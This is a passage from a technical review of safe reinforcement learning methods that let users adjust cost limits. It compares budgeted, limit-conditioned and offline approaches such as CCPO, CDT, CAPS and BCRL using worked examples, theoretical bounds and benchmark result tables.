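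The exact solution can become very large. In a 15-state model of customers searching for a product over 50 steps, V as a function of the budget averaged 3,066 straight pieces per state and took almost 18 minutes to compute. Merging similar pieces during the first 45 rounds of the calculation reduced the time to 29 seconds, with a maximum error of 0.21. With heavier merging, Boutilier and Lu solved a 451,582-state model that they built from a real advertiser's records.

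To carry out the plan, the agent must remember the budget assigned to the state it has reached. Boutilier and Lu compared this with a policy that treats the budget as a stock and only subtracts the money spent on each customer. For 1,000 simulated customers and a total budget of 10,000, the policy that assigns budgets to states earned 18,110, while the one that only subtracts spending earned 6,329. The gap nearly vanished in the model built from real records, where advertising had little influence on customers. At the tighter of the two budgets tested in that model, the policies earned 113,358 and 112,879, respectively.

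Dividing the budget also made spending uneven across customers. In one run with a budget of 10 per customer, average spending was 10.01, but the company spent more than 10 on 32.7% of customers and at least 15 on 28.7%. The company can tolerate this because low spending on some customers offsets high spending on others. Even so, total spending exceeded the overall budget in 13 of 30 trials, once by 11.7%. Redividing the remaining money among all customers at every step kept spending within the budget in all 100 trials and lowered the return by less than 1%. This remedy requires many customers at the same time, and it doesn't carry over to a robot that has just caused an accident, because other robots can't offset the harm.

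### Letting the policy choose its next budget

Boutilier and Lu's algorithm needs a finite list of states and their transition probabilities. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) removed both requirements in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*. Their policy takes the state and the current budget as inputs, and chooses an action together with a budget for the next step. A neural network predicts the future reward and future cost of each pair of action and next budget. The agent picks one pair or randomises between two. If the two pairs have predicted costs of 5 and 15 and the current budget is 8, the agent chooses the second with probability 0.3, so that the expected cost equals the budget.

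The next budget depends on the action but not on the state that follows. In the two-branch example, the agent must therefore set the budget before it knows whether it will reach A or B. Both states get a budget of 10, and the average return falls from 20 to 12.5.

Carrara and colleagues' method also lacks the usual guarantee of convergence. An ordinary Bellman update brings any two sets of value estimates closer together by at least the factor γ, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. They prove that their update can instead push two sets of estimates apart by any factor, because a tiny change in an action's predicted cost can put it over the limit and greatly change the best return. They still observed convergence in their experiments, and conjecture that it occurs when predicted reward changes slowly enough with predicted cost.

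The agent has to practise with small budgets as well as large ones, so each training episode starts with a budget drawn uniformly from the permitted range. In a maze with a risky, rewarding corridor and a safe, less rewarding one, an agent that explored only for reward gathered most of its data in the risky corridor. The policy trained on that data did badly at low budgets.

On two larger tasks, Carrara and colleagues' single model performed almost as well as a set of ten Lagrangian training runs. In the first task, a telephone system filled in a form by asking the caller to speak, which risked errors, or to use the keypad, which risked a hang-up. The cost was a hang-up, which can happen only once per call, so apart from discounting, limiting the average cost meant limiting the probability of a hang-up. The model stayed within the limit at every budget. In the second task, a car overtook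 slow traffic on a two-lane road, and the cost was the share of time it spent in the oncoming lane. With a budget of zero, the average cost was still about 0.1. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to a network that underestimated future costs.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, attach a risk allowance to each action and adjust it once the next state is known. The adjustment uses a second critic, which estimates the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve. Write m(s, a) for this minimum after taking action a in state s, and m(s′) for the minimum from the next state. Ignoring discounting, an action with allowance y gives the next state a budget of

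m(s′) + y − m(s, a).

Each next state's budget is thus the minimum it requires plus the same margin. Suppose an action with an allowance of 12 and no immediate cost leads with equal probability to a clear road, where the minimum is 0, or to a traffic jam, where it is 10. Then m(s, a) is 5, the margin is 7, and the budgets are 7 for the clear road and 17 for the traffic jam, which average 12.

This rule considers the minimum a state needs, but not how much return extra spending there would bring. In the two-branch example, the minimum is 0 in both A and B because the agent can always decline to buy. Each state therefore gets 10, and the average return is again 12.5. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that policies of this kind can be optimal in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible next state, so there is nothing to divide. Their proof doesn't cover random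 environments, for which they suggest learning in which next states extra risk is most useful.

ProSh's main purpose is safety during training. Before each action, a "shield" compares the policy's average allowance with the current budget. If the allowance is too high, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest predicted cost. With a budget of 5, an average allowance of 8 and a safest action that needs 2, it chooses the safest action half the time, which brings the average down to 5. If the starting budget covers the estimated minimum, the expected discounted cost is at most

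starting budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where Δ is the largest error in the second critic's estimates. The bound applies at every stage of training, but it is loose unless that critic is very accurate. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound.

In tests on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs each, ProSh kept its average cost below the limit throughout training on the half-cheetah and hopper. On PointGoal1-style navigation, it was much safer than most baselines but got less reward than CPO. Each task had one limit, either 5 or 10, so these experiments don't show how well a trained ProSh policy would respond to a new limit.

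### Predicting values at a limit no agent has tried

An agent can meet an average limit without a running budget. In the two-branch example, the best policy for a limit of 12 buys in A and stops in B, which it can do without tracking its spending. Altman's result extends this to the general case where reward and cost share a discount factor. A limit-conditioned policy can therefore take the original limit as its input throughout the episode, provided it learns the right behaviour for each limit.

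Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train such a policy after collecting data at only a few limits. Their method, CCPO, first learns to predict future reward and cost at the limits in between. It assumes that each prediction splits into two sets of features,

Q(s, a | b) = ψ(s, a) · z(b),

where ψ depends only on the state and action, z depends only on the limit b, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Reward and cost each have their own ψ and z.

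The earlier example with the actions "stay" and "stop" fits this form exactly. Staying earns 1, γ is 0.9, and the best memoryless policy for a limit b has an expected return of b. The value of staying is therefore 1 + 0.9b, which is the product of ψ = (1, 0.9) and z = (1, b). An agent that has learned the values 2.8 at b = 2 and 4.6 at b = 4 can calculate the value 3.7 at b = 3.

The theory also assumes that each entry of z is a polynomial in b of degree p, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of at most σ. This assumption is less safe. In the same example, staying forever earns 10, so limits above 10 no longer restrict the agent and the value of staying remains at 10. No polynomial can exactly reproduce the resulting kink at b = 10. Boutilier and Lu's solutions have many such kinks, though a smooth curve may still come close when the straight pieces are short.

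### From values to a policy

CCPO next calculates a target distribution over actions for each limit. If π is the current policy, the target is

q(a | s, b) ∝ π(a | s, b) · exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η),

where Q_r and Q_c are the predicted future reward and cost at that limit. The multiplier λ enforces the limit, and η controls how far the target may move from the current policy. Both come from a convex optimisation problem with two variables, which CCPO solves separately for each limit. As in WCSAC, the limit applies to predicted future cost averaged over visited states.

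For example, suppose the current policy is equally likely to choose a fast action, with a predicted reward of 10 and cost of 30, or a slow action, with a predicted reward of 6 and cost of 10. If η is 2, then λ = 0.3 gives the fast action a probability of 0.27 and the policy an expected cost of 15.4. Lowering λ to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.73 and the expected cost to 24.6. A looser limit leads to a smaller λ, so the policy chooses the fast action more often.

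In the last step, CCPO uses ordinary supervised learning to train one policy network to reproduce the targets for many limits at once, while restricting how much the policy can change at each limit. The network can learn a policy for a limit of 30 without any training episodes at that limit. But λ then depends entirely on the critics, and if they underestimate cost at that limit, there are no measured episode costs to raise λ. UCP avoids this by using finished episodes to update a multiplier for each starting budget, but it needs training episodes at all 31 budgets.

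Yao and colleagues bound the amount by which the expected discounted cost exceeds the limit:

excess ≤ k · B(p) · σK√M / N^β(p).

N is the number of training limits, which are spaced evenly over the range, M is the number of features, and K is the largest size any cost feature can have. For 95% confidence, k is 1.96. B and β depend on the polynomial's degree, p. Adding training limits lowers the bound, and lowers it faster when p is higher, because β grows with p.

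When σ = 0, the bound is zero even if the neural network has learned the features badly. Even with perfect features, one limit can't determine a straight line and two can't determine a quadratic, so a bound of zero makes sense only when N is larger than p. The bound also covers only average cost, so the disaster policy from the earlier comparison would meet a limit of 24 with no excess. The bound for ProSh and Carrara and colleagues' constraint also cover only expected cost.

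### Three training limits, thirteen tests

The experiments used five simulated tasks in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" had to run fast or move in a circle without leaving a safe area. Yao and colleagues collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested the policy at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. Ten of the thirteen test limits were new, and four of those were below 20 or above 60. Each result is an average over five training runs with 50 episodes each.

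They compared CCPO with two simple alternatives. The first appends the limit to the state and trains on the same three limits, using a Lagrangian version of either SAC or DDPG, which also learns from stored experience. The second trains a separate policy for each of those limits and blends the two whose limits are nearest to the new one. It weights the policies for 20 and 40 equally for a limit of 30, and by 1.5 and −0.5 for a limit of 10. Probabilities can't be negative, so the blend must combine the policies' actions rather than their action probabilities.

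The table shows the average violation, which Yao and colleagues define as the part of an episode's total cost above the limit.

| Task | CCPO | Limit appended, SAC | Limit appended, DDPG | Blended PPO | Blended TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 2.81 | 3.11 | 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 14.48 | 9.09 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 19.62 | 0.45 | 6.55 |
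| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 11.33 | 9.46 | 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 23.69 | 5.16 | 0.22 |

This measure is defined as the expected excess, so it gives some evidence about overshoots that the theory does not account for. But averaging over thirteen limits can hide a large violation at one of them.

Appending the limit gave much larger violations than CCPO on every task. In Drone-Circle, the SAC version exceeded the limit by 13.24 on average, compared with 0.32 for CCPO, though its return was 10% higher (694 against 631). Yao and colleagues explain that three limits are too few for the network to learn how its behaviour should change with the limit. The comparison therefore tests how well each method learns from three limits, and appending the limit might still work if a new one were drawn for every training episode, as Carrara and colleagues did with budgets. More training limits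 may not be enough, since UCP-Mean trained on 31 budgets and still often broke its average limit. However, its policy saw only the remaining budget, not the one it had started with.

A more basic weakness of blending is that if one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average of their actions may lead straight into it. Blended PPO kept violations low in Drone-Circle, but its return was only 393. Choosing between the two dedicated policies by coin toss at the start of each episode would avoid this problem. If the policies had average costs of 20 and 40, the resulting average cost would be exactly 30, and the return would be the average of theirs. However, this works only for limits between those used in training, and half of the episodes would follow the policy with an average cost of 40.

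Ant-Run is the exception. Blended TRPO exceeded the limits by 0.22 on average, compared with 3.13 for CCPO, a gap larger than the variation between training runs. Its return was 5% lower. Yao and colleagues nevertheless write that every baseline generalised poorly on this task.

They also left Ant-Run out of a test of how many dedicated policies blending would need. On the other four tasks, doubling the number of training limits from three to six reduced blended TRPO's average violation from 16.7 to 12.5, while CCPO's was 0.69 with only three limits. Including Ant-Run would not change the overall ranking. With three limits, the average violation over all five tasks is 13.4 for blended TRPO and 1.2 for CCPO, though much of that difference comes from Drone-Run alone.

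Removing parts of CCPO suggests that its factored value functions matter most for safety. In Drone-Circle, removing them raised the violation from 0.32 to 8.67, while removing the policy step raised it to 2.36. The violations ranked in the same order in every task except Ball-Circle. The policy step improved the return in all five tasks, but it requires solving many small optimisation problems during training.

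Yao and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, CCPO is the first successful method trained by interaction that adapts to unseen limits without retraining while staying safe. Carrara and colleagues had already trained a policy for a continuous range of budgets in 2019, and Sootla and colleagues had run a Sauté RL policy at budgets it was not trained on. CCPO is more distinctive in adapting to unseen limits using data from only three limits.

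### Work since 2023

Later methods also address safety during training and transfer between tasks. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to learn one policy that works for any limit from zero to the episode length and is safe with high probability from training through operation. Safe here means that the policy's average cost meets the limit, so single episodes may still exceed it. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains the agent to predict how many steps it is from unsafe states, a quantity that doesn't depend on the limit. Reusing this knowledge and the policy from the PointButton1 task helped CPO learn the PointGoal1 task from less data at several limits.

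Factored value functions can also help when the definition of cost changes, such as when obstacles move. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) separate the environment's dynamics from its rewards and costs, so adapting to a new cost function means updating one matrix of weights instead of the whole network. This makes retraining faster, but the policy still doesn't take the cost limit as an input.

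Much of the newest work on adjustable limits trains policies on recorded data. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one policy for several limits this way, and *CORMA* (2026) tests unseen combinations of several budgets. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts a cost budget at deployment and adapts to new tasks from the agent's growing history, without changing the network's weights. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) lets the budget update depend on the next state as well as the action, so the update can both subtract past costs and give A and B different budgets.

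## Adjustable limits learned from recorded data

Most of the methods so far learn by acting, so the agent breaks its limit many times before it learns to stay within it. Offline safe reinforcement learning avoids this by learning only from recorded episodes, such as logs of ship movements or human driving. The recordings list states, actions, rewards and costs, often from several unknown policies. From these, the agent must learn a policy with a high return whose average cost stays within a limit.

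Recorded data have no built-in cost limit. If some episodes have a cost of 5 and others a cost of 60, the data already contain both cautious and reckless behaviour. The algorithm can label each episode with its cost and learn how behaviour changes with the label, whereas CCPO had to run agents at chosen limits to collect its data.

Enforcing a single fixed limit is also harder offline. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same error to every estimate of return does no harm, because the same policy still looks best. But a Lagrangian algorithm compares its cost estimate with a fixed number. If the critic estimates a cost of 9 when the true cost is 12, a limit of 10 looks satisfied, and the multiplier λ falls when it should rise. An online agent may discover the error in its next few episodes, but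 an offline agent gets no new episodes.

### The DSRL benchmark

Researchers usually compare offline methods on DSRL, a public collection of recorded episodes from 38 simulated tasks. Twenty-one tasks come from Safety Gymnasium and eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has running and circling tasks like those used to test CCPO. The other nine come from the driving simulator MetaDrive and differ in road difficulty and traffic. Researchers train each method on the recordings, then run its policy in the simulator to score it.

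The normalised return is 0 for the lowest return in the recordings and 1 for the highest. The normalised cost is the policy's average cost divided by the limit, so a policy passes if its normalised cost is at most 1. The usual limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. The published score is normally the average over all three limits.

This average is a poor test of whether a policy follows its limit. A policy with a cost of 24 at every limit has normalised costs of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3 at limits of 20, 40 and 80. It exceeds the strictest limit, but its average of 0.7 counts as a pass. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) included a baseline that copies the recorded actions and does not take the limit as an input. It passed 10 of the 38 tasks by this measure.

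### Asking for a return and a cost

A Decision Transformer chooses actions by predicting them, much as a language model predicts the next word. In training, it is given recent states and actions and the return still to come, and it learns to predict the recorded action. After training, the user enters a desired return instead of a recorded one.

Liu and colleagues' Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) adds the cost still to come as an input. The user might ask for a return of 80 and a cost of 10. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the return target and the cost just incurred from the cost target. The cost target is therefore the remaining budget, which is the stock with its sign reversed.

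The model is trained to match both targets, but the user wants as much return as possible and only a cap on cost. If the best recorded episode with a cost of at most 10 earned 60, a request for 80 at that cost is impossible, and the model may miss either target. Liu and colleagues add artificial examples to train it to miss the return target and stay within the cost limit. They draw an impossible pair of targets, find the best recorded episode within the requested cost, and relabel it with those targets. For targets of 80 and 10, if that episode earned 60 and cost 8, they add 20 to its return target and 2 to its cost target at every step and leave its actions unchanged. CDT also predicts a distribution over actions instead of a single action.

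They tested CDT on five tasks that involved running or moving in circles. To obtain varied recordings, they trained a Lagrangian version of PPO while gradually loosening its limit, then thinned the data so that no combination of return and cost dominated. The table shows results at a limit of 10, averaged over the tasks, with 20 episodes for each of three training runs.

| Method | Normalised return | Normalised cost | Tasks within the limit |
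|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.83 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without artificial examples | 0.85 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost target | 0.86 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| Copying only the safe episodes | 0.71 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| Lagrangian baseline (BCQ-Lag) | 0.79 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |

Adding a cost target to the input was not enough to keep the model's cost within that target. Without the artificial examples, raising the requested return also raised the cost until it exceeded the limit. Predicting a single action raised the average normalised cost to 4.55, mostly because of the Car-Run task, where it reached 17.5.

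In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the return target fixed and changed the cost target. Within the range of recorded costs, CDT's average cost rose and fell with the target and stayed below it. When the target exceeded the highest recorded cost, both cost and return levelled off. A simpler model that received the limit as a constant input handled limits within the recorded range fairly well. Beyond that range, its cost rose sharply in Car-Run and its return fell in the other tasks.

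These results concern average cost, and CDT guarantees neither the average nor the cost of a single episode. Its main weakness is that it doesn't separate skill from luck. Suppose an agent can play safe, which earns 5 and costs nothing, or gamble, which always earns 10 but has a 10% chance of costing 100. A user asks for a return of 10 and a cost of 0. Every recorded episode with those totals is a successful gamble, so a model that has learned the data perfectly will always gamble. Its average cost will be 10, and a tenth of its episodes will cost 100. Liu and colleagues filter out isolated lucky episodes, but the filter wouldn't help here because 90% of the gambles succeed.

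### Adding a penalty to the sequence model

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps CDT's two targets but changes what the model learns from. The method, RCDT, gives each recorded episode a weight that grows with its return R and shrinks as its cost C passes a reference level c_ref:

weight = exp(aR) / (1 + exp(−g(c_ref − C))).

The constants a and g set how strongly return and cost matter. With g = 0.1 and a reference of 40, an episode with a cost of 20 counts about seven times as much as an episode with the same return and a cost of 60.

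RCDT also trains critics to predict future reward and future cost. As the model learns to predict recorded actions, its training objective adds a bonus for actions with a high predicted return and a penalty of λ times their predicted cost. RCDT adjusts λ as in the ordinary Lagrangian method, by comparing the average predicted cost with a reference level. But it uses only one λ and one reference level per dataset, whatever limits users later request, whereas UCP has a separate multiplier for each of its 31 budgets. A low reference level could therefore make the policy too cautious for a user who allows a high cost. Because RCDT adjusts λ using a critic's predictions, it also still depends on the kind of estimate that Liu and colleagues distrusted.

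The tests used 34 of the DSRL tasks, leaving out the four Button tasks, with five training runs per task. On 29 tasks, RCDT's average normalised cost was at most 1, compared with 23 tasks for CDT. The improvement was largest in MetaDrive, where the average return rose from 0.40 with CDT to 0.69 with RCDT and the cost fell from 0.95 to 0.71. In Safety Gymnasium, the return rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and the cost fell from 1.09 to 0.95.

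RCDT still failed badly on some tasks. Its normalised cost was 1.78 in PointGoal2 and 2.46 in CarCircle2, and in CarCircle1 it was 2.14, higher than CDT's 1.78. TraC, a baseline that learns to imitate good episodes and avoid bad ones, met the limit in 30 tasks, one more than RCDT. But TraC needs separate training for each limit, and its average return was lower than RCDT's in all three suites.

An experiment that removed RCDT's parts one at a time gives little evidence about these failures, because it used three Velocity tasks in which plain CDT's cost was already less than a third of the limit. Removing the cost penalty raised the normalised cost from 0.46 to 0.82 for the swimmer and from 0.45 to 0.54 for the hopper, without changing the return. Both versions stayed within the limit, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would bring the cost of a policy that exceeds the limit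 back within it.

### Switching between policies

Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching (CAPS), a method from Chemingui and colleagues, does not need a target return. It trains at least two policies, one that maximises return and one that minimises cost, and can add others that maximise return minus a multiple of cost. It also learns two critics. One predicts future return, and the other predicts the lowest future cost the agent could achieve after a given action.

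At each step, every policy proposes an action, and CAPS chooses among them as follows:

1. It keeps an action if the cost so far plus the lowest predicted future cost after that action is at most the limit.
2. Among the actions it has kept, it takes the one with the highest predicted return.
3. If it has kept none, it takes the action with the lowest predicted future cost.

Suppose the limit is 40 and the agent has used 25. A shortcut would bring the lowest possible future cost to 12, and a more reckless one would bring it to 20. CAPS rejects the reckless shortcut because 25 + 20 is more than 40, but may take the other. The user can change the limit at any time because it appears only in the first rule and no training depends on it.

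The guarantee assumes a perfect cost critic and a set of policies that includes the one with the lowest possible cost. Let m be the lowest expected cost achievable from the start, b the limit and T the number of steps. The expected total cost of CAPS is then at most

max(m, b) + Tε,

where ε measures how much luck matters. To find ε, we take each action, compare the lowest expected future costs of the states it might lead to, and note the difference between the highest and the lowest. The largest such difference is ε. In a deterministic environment, ε is 0, and every episode stays within the limit if the limit is achievable.

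The gamble shows why the extra term is needed. With a limit of 10, the first gamble passes the test because its expected cost is exactly 10. A win incurs no cost, so the agent still has 10 left and may keep gambling until it loses. Given ten chances to gamble, it loses in 65% of episodes, so its average cost is 65 instead of 10. This is within the guarantee because ε is 100 here. Over 1,000 steps, even an ε of 0.1 adds 100 to the bound.

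On DSRL, the version of CAPS built on the offline algorithm IQL met the limit in 34 of the 38 tasks, and a version built on SAC met it in 30. Chemingui and colleagues report that CDT met it in 19. Both CAPS versions used only two policies. Using four policies improved the results somewhat, but using eight brought no substantial further gain.

Part of this safety came from the agent doing very little. In Safety Gymnasium, the IQL version's average return was 0.36 at a normalised cost of 0.72, compared with CDT's return of 0.54 at a cost of 1.66. In CarButton1, the IQL version's return was −0.01, slightly below the lowest return in the recordings.

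The two policies share most of one neural network, which improved the overall results but made the cautious policy less cautious. On CarGoal1 with the SAC version, a separately trained cautious policy had a cost near 0 and a normalised return of about −0.1. With the shared network, its return rose to about 0.33 and its cost to about 20. A fallback policy with a cost of about 20 can't keep an agent within a limit of 10, and it also doesn't meet the assumption behind the guarantee.

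### Which states fit the budget

BCRL, the method in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, starts from the same cost critic but trains a policy that takes the budget as an input. It defines a state as safe for a budget δ if the lowest expected future cost from that state is at most δ. An action is safe for δ if the lowest expected future cost after taking it, including its immediate cost, is at most δ. Neither definition involves reward, so BCRL can learn the safe sets first and then look for the best policy within them, without a multiplier.

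The budget has to change after each step. In a deterministic environment, BCRL subtracts the cost, as Sauté RL does. Choosing only safe actions is then equivalent to meeting the limit and rules out no acceptable deterministic policy. In a random environment, this update would allow the repeated gambles that CAPS allows. BCRL therefore divides the budget as ProSh does, giving each next state its lowest expected future cost plus the same margin.

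In the gamble, the expected cost equals the budget of 10, so the margin is 0. After a win, the new budget is 0 and the agent can't gamble again. After a loss, the new budget is 100, which covers the now unavoidable cost. The average cost is now 10, as the user asked.

If the limit is achievable, the critics are perfect and the policy chooses only safe actions, the expected discounted cost never exceeds the limit. This guarantee covers only the average, and BCRL by design gives some episodes a budget above the limit. For example, suppose half of the layouts can be completed at no cost, the other half cost at least 20, and the limit is 25. BCRL then starts the easy layouts with a budget of 15 and the hard ones with 35. A budget of 10 also allows a single gamble with a 10% chance of costing 100. The expected excess over that budget is 9, so a strict constraint on expected excess would rule the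 gamble out.

The rule can also be too strict for an average limit because, like ProSh, it ignores how much return extra budget would bring. In the earlier two-branch example, BCRL doesn't have enough budget for the purchase in either state and earns nothing, while the best plan earns 20.

A test on a small grid world compared BCRL with the optimum, which linear programming can calculate when the environment is known. An adjustable share of the agent's moves went wrong at random. BCRL met both budgets in every case where a solution existed, and its return was slightly below the optimum. The gap closed as the moves became more reliable. However, the two-branch example shows that the gap can be as large as the whole return in other environments.

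BCRL pairs each recorded step with a random budget large enough to make the recorded action safe, calculates the next budget, and trains an ordinary offline algorithm on the result. An action that needs a large budget to be safe appears only with large budgets, while one that needs little appears with nearly all of them, so every recorded step is useful. To keep the trained policy safe, BCRL relies on offline algorithms' tendency to stay close to the actions in their data, but nothing forces the policy to choose safe actions.

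The table shows the DSRL results from *Beyond Hard Constraints* for three adjustable methods, with the average normalised return and then the average normalised cost in each suite.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 21 of 38 | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| CAPS | 34 of 38 | 0.36, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.38, 0.54 |
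| BCRL | 38 of 38 | 0.38, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.81 |

BCRL was the only method to meet the limit in every task, and it had the highest return among the safe methods in 16 of them. The MetaDrive results use the version that simply subtracts costs, and the others use the version for random environments. Training took a few minutes on one graphics card, compared with two to three hours for the baselines, though the comparison is approximate. As with CAPS, some of the safe policies were useless. In CarButton2, for example, BCRL's normalised return was −0.20, well below the lowest return in the recordings.

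Many single episodes probably exceeded the limit. In PointButton1, BCRL's normalised cost was 0.79 ± 2.10. If every cost were within the limit, between 0 and 1, the standard deviation couldn't be much above 0.5. So if the second figure is a standard deviation, some costs must have been far above the limit. The same is true of all twelve Goal, Button and Push tasks, where the second figure was at least 0.58. The theorem covers discounted cost, but DSRL uses undiscounted totals, so the theorem doesn't directly guarantee that even the average stays within the limit on this benchmark.

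Results for the same baseline also differ between papers. On MetaDrive's medium-difficulty task with dense traffic, CDT's normalised cost was 0.29 in Chemingui and colleagues' tests, but 2.41 in *Beyond Hard Constraints* and 2.51 in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A difference of one or two tasks between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

BCRL's most realistic test used about two years of recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The agent steered one vessel through the most congested fifth of the scenes. It received a reward for reaching its destination and a cost for coming within 555 metres of another ship.

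| Navigator | Reached the destination | Rate of close encounters | Average distance from the captain's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 100% | 30% | 0 m |
| BCRL | 88% | 26% | 52 m |
| CAPS | 73% | 23% | 87 m |

BCRL had slightly fewer close encounters than the captains but failed to arrive in 12% of episodes. CAPS was a little safer and arrived less often. The other ships replayed their recorded routes and couldn't react to the agent, so the test doesn't show how real traffic would respond to it.

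### How the data restrict the choice of limit

An agent can't learn to follow a limit if the recordings contain nothing relevant to it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* expresses this in a bound for models such as CDT. Let α be the probability that an episode in the recordings matches the requested return and cost, given its starting state. Let ε now be the largest probability that a step turns out differently from its usual result. If an episode has H steps and rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, the gap between the requested total and the average total is at most proportional to

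ε(1/α + 2)H².

The bound assumes unlimited data and a perfectly trained model. If 10% of the recorded episodes match the request, the bracket is 12, and if 1% do, it is 102. The bound is loosest for requests that combine a high return with a low cost, because few recorded episodes achieve both. If no episode matches, α is 0 and there is no bound. In a deterministic environment, ε is 0, so the model can exactly meet any request that the data contain. Randomness makes the bound very loose. With α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in ten million to keep the bound near 10, even if the constant of proportionality is 1.

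The published inequality bounds only how far the average cost can fall below the target, but safety depends on how far it can rise above the target. Applying the same argument to the negative of the cost should give an upper bound.

CDT draws the cost targets for its artificial examples from between the lowest and highest costs in the data, so the lowest recorded cost is a natural lower limit for it. Methods with a cost critic can sometimes go lower. Suppose that one recorded episode has a cost of 0 in its first half and 30 in its second, another has 30 and then 0, and both pass through the same state halfway. No recorded episode has a total cost below 30, but a critic trained step by step can estimate a total of 0 for the first half of one episode followed by the second half of the other. This works only if the state really is the same, and it can't produce safe behaviour that appears in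 none of the recordings.

In practice, the methods fail most often when the limits are strict. Chemingui and colleagues tested six pairs of limits without retraining the policies, and counted the tasks in which each policy met its limit.

| Limit in Safety Gymnasium | Limit in the other suites | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 18 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
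| 20 | 10 | 28 of 38 | 24 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| 30 | 15 | 31 of 38 | 29 of 38 | 19 of 38 |
| 40 | 20 | 33 of 38 | 32 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| 60 | 30 | 33 of 38 | 34 of 38 | 22 of 38 |
| 80 | 40 | 33 of 38 | 35 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

The second row contains the strictest of DSRL's usual limits. CAPS with IQL met them in 28 tasks, compared with 34 when its score was averaged over three limits. At half those limits, it failed in more than half of the tasks. Chemingui and colleagues consider this reasonable because the benchmark was designed for higher limits, but a user who wants an adjustable limit may well want to tighten it.

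In one test of RCDT, removing the 40% of recorded episodes with the highest returns showed how much the methods depend on good examples. For the hopper, RCDT's normalised return fell from 0.80 to 0.46 and its normalised cost rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while CDT's return fell from 0.61 to 0.27. For the half-cheetah, both methods had a return of 0.86 after the removal, but CDT's normalised cost rose from 0.04 to 1.64 and RCDT's rose only to 0.75. RCDT did worse for the swimmer, where its return fell from 0.68 to 0.43, while CDT kept its return of 0.63 and stayed within the limit.

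## What it costs to leave the limit open

An adjustable policy has to learn many behaviours in the training time that a dedicated policy uses to learn one. The cleanest way to measure the effect is to compare an adjustable agent with a dedicated one that is otherwise the same. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained such pairs for UCP, which limits expected excess, and for UCP-Mean, which limits average cost. The dedicated version of each agent keeps the stock, the critics and the number of training steps, but starts every training episode with the same budget, so it needs a separate run for each of the four budgets they tested (0, 5, 15 and 25).

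### Return and safety at a limit of 25

The table compares UCP with its dedicated version at a budget of 25. Expected excess is again the share of episodes over 25 multiplied by their average overshoot.

| Task | UCP: return | Episodes over 25 | Expected excess | Dedicated: return | Episodes over 25 | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 33.3 | 9.4% | 0.60 | 30.1 | 0.7% | 0.06 |
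| CarGoal2 | 12.5 | 20.5% | 4.26 | 10.4 | 3.9% | 1.22 |
| PointButton2 | 9.2 | 17.4% | 3.32 | 4.9 | 4.1% | 0.69 |
| CarCircle1 | 22.6 | 7.5% | 0.69 | 19.4 | 0.4% | 0.08 |
| PointCircle2 | 43.1 | 0.2% | under 0.01 | 42.5 | 6.7% | 0.35 |
| Walker2d | 2,995 | 22.9% | 1.10 | 2,926 | 1.2% | 0.03 |

The adjustable policy, UCP, had the higher return in all sixteen Navigation tasks, though the margins of error overlap slightly on CarGoal1. It also exceeded the budget more often in fifteen of them. On CarGoal1, violations rose more than tenfold, from 0.7% to 9.4%. Moghimi and Ávila Pires call this increase slight and prefer UCP because its average cost stays below the budget. Both agents trained on a limit on expected excess, and by that measure the dedicated version did better in fourteen of the sixteen tasks. UCP's overshoots were usually smaller, but they were so much more frequent that its total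 excess was still higher.

A user could remove much of this extra risk by entering a lower budget. On CarGoal1, the dedicated policy for a budget of 25 had a return of 30.1 and an average cost of only 2.9. UCP with a budget of 5 had the same return and an average cost of 2.2. In nine of the sixteen tasks, UCP at one of its lower budgets matched or exceeded the dedicated policy's return without a higher average cost. In some others, the dedicated policy was still better. On PointGoal1, for example, it had a return of 23.3 at an average cost of 1.9, while UCP had 20.6 at the same cost. These comparisons use average cost because the published results don't include how often UCP exceeds 25 when its budget is 5. An average of 2.2 guarantees only that the rate is below 9%.

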